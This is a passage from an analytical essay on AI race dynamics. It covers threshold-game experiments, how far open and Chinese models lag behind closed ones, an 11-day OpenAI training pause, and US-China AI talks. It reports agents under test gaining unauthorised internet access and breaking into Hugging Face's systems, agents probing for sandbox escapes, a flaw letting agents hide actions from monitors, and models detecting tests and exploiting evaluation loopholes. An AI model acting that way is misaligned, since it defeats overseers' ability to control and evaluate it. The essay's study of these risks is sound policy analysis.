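| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, the groups were right not to pay, since they could expect to keep more money by accepting the danger. The result at 90 percent is more worrying, because half the groups failed, most of them narrowly, even though each player would have been five times better off if everyone paid than if nobody did. A player who trusted the other five to give €100 between them stood to gain by adding the last €20. As in a trust dilemma, the players had to be confident in one another, and the groups that failed lacked that confidence even though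 everyone knew the exact target and risk.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), 400 participants played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten chips cost a player €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, which players did not always know, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players could suggest a group target and make pledges, but the pledges were not binding.

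When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. They did about as well when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and the groups were almost certain to suffer the loss.

The payoffs explain why. If a group has exactly the 150 chips it needs, a player who holds one back loses €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1/R. To the player who pays for it, the chip is then worth

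€15 ÷ R + €0.05.

When R is 100, the last chip is worth €0.20 to the player who buys it, far less than the €1 it costs, but €2 to the whole group of ten. Uncertainty about the threshold has therefore turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. By this formula, the last chip is worth buying for an individual player only if R is below about 16.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges for the tipping point in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide, with a sharp dividing line between the two. Research that only somewhat reduces the uncertainty may therefore not change behaviour.

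If governments respond in the same way, voluntary restraint on AI is less likely to work. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, and the plausible range is wide. The experiments suggest that agreement on where the danger begins could improve cooperation a great deal, while more precise estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be would help little. Governments could agree on an artificial limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training, but crossing it would not itself cause a disaster, so the incentive to respect it would have to come from penalties.

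### Role-playing an AI race

The threshold games lack an important part of a race, a prize for finishing first. Role-playing exercises include one. In Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments and technology companies while AI becomes more powerful over several rounds. They choose research projects and policies, negotiate with one another, and may spy or sabotage. Facilitators decide the outcomes.

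*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns that facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The AI Futures Project also ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

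These exercises are useful for discovering moves and problems that a formal model leaves out, but they are weak evidence about how likely any outcome is. The designers decide how fast AI improves and how dangerous it is in the game, so a game in which racing usually ends badly may only reflect their beliefs. Participants choose to attend, and many already worry about AI. The facilitators' account of 43 games is not an experiment, because nobody randomly assigned groups to a close race or a wide lead.

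Governments face far higher stakes than the players in either kind of game. The students could lose at most a few tens of euros, and the role-players could lose nothing. A government also has advisers, spies, inspectors and years to build trust, which could make cooperation easier than among strangers in a laboratory. But leaders also face elections, rivals at home and generals like Groves who want certainty before they will slow down. It is hard to say which differences matter most, so the share of student groups that failed is almost no guide to the chance that an agreement between the United States and China would fail.

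Differences between versions of the same experiment are more reliable. Barrett and Dannenberg's players were equally young and anonymous and played for similar sums whether or not they knew the threshold, so those features can't explain why cooperation collapsed only in the groups that didn't know it. The incentive behind the collapse also doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. If every sum were a billion times larger, the last chip would still be worth only a fifth of what its buyer paid.

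## Observation: what AI development in 2025 and 2026 shows about the models' inputs

Historical cases and games show how people act when they are unsure about a rival or a danger. AI development provides more direct evidence about the models' inputs. Researchers now measure the lead regularly, but they know much less about how rivals respond to restraint, how dangerous existing systems are, how much safety research achieves, and whether AI increases or reduces other dangers.

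### How far behind open and Chinese models are

The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through services those companies control. Many of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, come from China. Analysts therefore often treat how far open models lag behind closed ones as a rough measure of how far China lags behind the United States.

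Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag in May 2026 with an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for the same skills. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared a Chinese model with American ones.

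| Estimate (2026) | What it compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter count |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It counted the leading model as not clearly better if the open one scored higher in at least 5 percent of resampled results. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

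Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Both scores have a margin of error of several points, so the two models may count as level under Epoch's main method.

Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months, which is close to the figure from CAISI, whose tests included two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on.

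AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched closed models from February. On a longer simulated attack on a company network, it matched one from the previous November. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April.

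A joint test in July supports that caution. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the simulated attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 had overtaken the best earlier open model but was still far behind the most capable models.

Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which can make it look much smaller. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October analysis in which DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic's 83.4. When both models are near the top of a scale, a few points can represent months of progress. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek's model lost 14 percent more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6).

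Analysts also disagree about the trend. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad or to train on the outputs of American models. The nine-month figure is a guess about the effect of recent rules.

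### What a lead of a few months allows

These estimates are close to the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months for the leading country's lead. If the leader stopped and the follower kept its usual pace, the lead would last only that long. In Gan's basic scenario, a four-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 63 percent, and an eight-month pause to about 51 percent. The difference between Epoch's figure and CAISI's therefore changes the risk by about 12 percentage points.

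A year's pause, which would cut the risk to 40 percent, is possible only if the follower slows down too. A follower four months behind would have to drop to a third of its usual speed, and one eight months behind to two-thirds. Chinese developers could slow down this much if they depend heavily on American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on this method. Only a pause by American companies would show how much Chinese developers slow down without new American models to learn from.

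Democracies' lead in AI is central to "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In passages quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible.

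Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that in practice it is "the larger, the better". If so, no measurement could show that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down. She also objects to treating China's resources as capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to turn that power into AI research. American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles by counting what factories could build.

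Her argument about the level of fear is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the present lead is long enough. By Gan's figures, the lead a country needs depends on the length of the pause, and a government could publish both numbers before pausing. It could then decide whether to pause by comparing the measured lead with the published requirement.

### What happened when a company paused

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet without permission. It resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

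Competitors kept releasing models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash the same month. These releases are almost no evidence of how rivals respond to restraint, since a company that releases a model two days into a competitor's pause must have trained it beforehand. To detect a response, researchers would need to check whether rivals changed their later training runs, budgets or safety testing.

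The pause was also too short to put OpenAI at much of a disadvantage. According to Epoch's data, the company released new versions of GPT-5 every four to eight weeks between December 2025 and April 2026, so an 11-day pause might not have delayed even one release. In Gan's scenario, a pause of that length at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk by only about one percentage point, a change too small to detect by watching events.

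A year-long absence by the leader would change the incentives. Rivals would have time to redirect investment, recruit staff and plan new data centres around it. The leader would lose customers and perhaps its entire lead, and its government might intervene. A follower close to overtaking could speed up, as in some cases of the model by Roussel and colleagues, or the leader's example could persuade it to slow down. A rival has little reason to do either when the leader is due back within weeks.

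OpenAI paused to repair its own security and did not make its restart depend on what others did, so the pause doesn't test Fudenberg and Koh's theory of mutual restraint. A test would need at least two companies that each held back only as long as the other did.

Chinese companies have slowed for a different reason. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models under the name Z.ai, postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. If those reports are right, export rules can delay a rival, but the delay is not evidence that the rival would slow down voluntarily.

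### What governments have agreed to

The US government has not adopted Amodei's aim of pacing. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report of 14 September that Trump thought a smart president was all that was needed to rein AI in. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, though he added that it needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI.)

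Other American politicians and executives want more caution. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people might not keep control of a superintelligence, and that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The government has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says the framework reportedly leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once they are public.

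The United States and China agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported on 26 September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They describe the same two measures, talks on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but the American statement uses the term "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

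According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped that in Shenzhen the United States and China would agree to try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

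None of these aims limits the speed of development. An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report, so it could not replace the monitoring that Gan's two-country pause requires. It could still reduce the danger of war by letting one government explain that an alarming event was an accident. Shared testing methods could help governments agree on where the danger begins, which made a large difference in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

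### Harm from systems still being tested

Bostrom's model of a pause before launch and Fudenberg and Koh's model of rival firms both assume that a system cannot cause a catastrophe while its developer is still testing it. That assumption is hard to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

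Nobody has described these incidents as catastrophes, and we can't derive a hazard rate from them. Gan assumes an operating hazard of about 0.002 a month for the first system in his scenario. If agents caused ten serious incidents a month, that figure would imply that one in 5,000 such incidents led to an irreversible loss of control. The actual share could be far smaller or far larger, and we can't determine it by counting minor incidents. An accident in which a person quickly regains control may have little in common with one in which an AI is capable enough to keep people from regaining it.

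The incidents affect how to design a pause. OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models internally, which removed part of the risk of running them while repairs went on. A pause on training alone would have left those models running inside the company.

Testing may also be getting less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous and safe systems always pass a test. If dangerous systems pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 33 percent. If they recognise the test and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers it only to 47 percent. Bostrom's policy of launching early when a system keeps passing would then be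 much riskier than it appears in his model.

### What safety work has achieved

OpenAI's pause also provides some evidence about safety productivity. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unnoticed software flaws and badly configured services, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before restarting. It also said it had found no route that agents could easily use undetected by its monitors.

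The agents did useful safety work in days, which supports one part of the case for reaching more capable AI before pausing. But the same abilities made that work necessary, and a weaker model would have been less likely to escape.

The Straits Times reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

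One input to the models is the share of all later hazard that the research removes, which a count of repaired flaws doesn't measure. Suppose a team eliminates 90 percent of the danger from the failures it knows about. If those failures account for a fifth of the total hazard, the work removes 18 percent of it, but if they account for four-fifths, the work removes 72 percent. In Gan's scenario, the first result equals about two months of ordinary safety research and the second about fifteen months, though the researchers would see the same success in both cases.

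The same difficulty applies to any experiment in which researchers choose the failures in advance, because they can choose only failures they have thought of and can score. A catastrophe may come from a failure that nobody anticipated or that appears only in more capable systems. OpenAI's repairs made it harder for AI agents to escape, which lowers operating hazard, but did not change what the agents try to do.

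A better study would have one team build hidden failures into a set of models and a second team, which hasn't been told what the failures are, try to find and fix them. Researchers could repeat this with each new generation of models to see whether the success rate falls. They would still have to judge how closely the planted failures resemble dangerous ones, but they would learn how quickly safety methods go out of date. That affects when Gan's developer should pause.

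### Whether AI is reducing other dangers

The case for speed depends partly on AI removing other dangers, and computer security is the field with the most evidence. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and the tool's developers have since released corrected versions. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack, and the networking company Cisco has released open models that search code for weaknesses.

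AI helps attackers too. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use it in real attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

The Brotli flaw had a similar history. Developers fixed it in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. In both cases, users remained exposed because they had not received a fix that already existed. Software makers could reduce this danger by releasing updates faster, whatever the pace of AI development.

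Defenders usually get the best models first, because the leading closed models are ahead of the models anyone can download. AISI calls this head start a preparation time and estimates that it lasts four to seven months. Attackers then gain similar abilities with fewer safeguards and often at a lower price. AISI paid about $85 for one long run with a leading closed model from the previous winter, and it estimates that a run with GLM-5.2 would cost $46.

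If the leading developers paused while open models kept improving, defenders would have a shorter head start with the next abilities, though attackers would not get today's abilities any sooner. A pause is therefore safer if governments also restrict the release of open models with dangerous abilities, or if companies use the time to protect the systems attackers are most likely to target.

Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The Next Web quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, another expert in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different targets, since a large technology company can install a new defence much faster than a hospital. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked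 the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in April that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was only months away.

The evidence on biology is thinner and more worrying. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These precautions aren't evidence that anyone has used AI to build such a weapon, and they don't measure how much the chance of an attack has risen.

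Those safeguards may also protect people for only a limited time. If open models reach the same biological abilities with a lag similar to the one in hacking, people could get those abilities without the safeguards within a year. AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

Most cyberattacks do damage that society can repair, so they add little to the risk of extinction, though they matter to someone who counts present deaths and economic losses. An engineered pandemic could do permanent harm. So on the impersonal view, even strong evidence that AI improves computer security would do little to justify speed, while a small increase in biological risk could matter a lot. Nobody has measured how much existing systems have changed the background hazard, so we can't tell whether they have shortened the best delay in the launch model.
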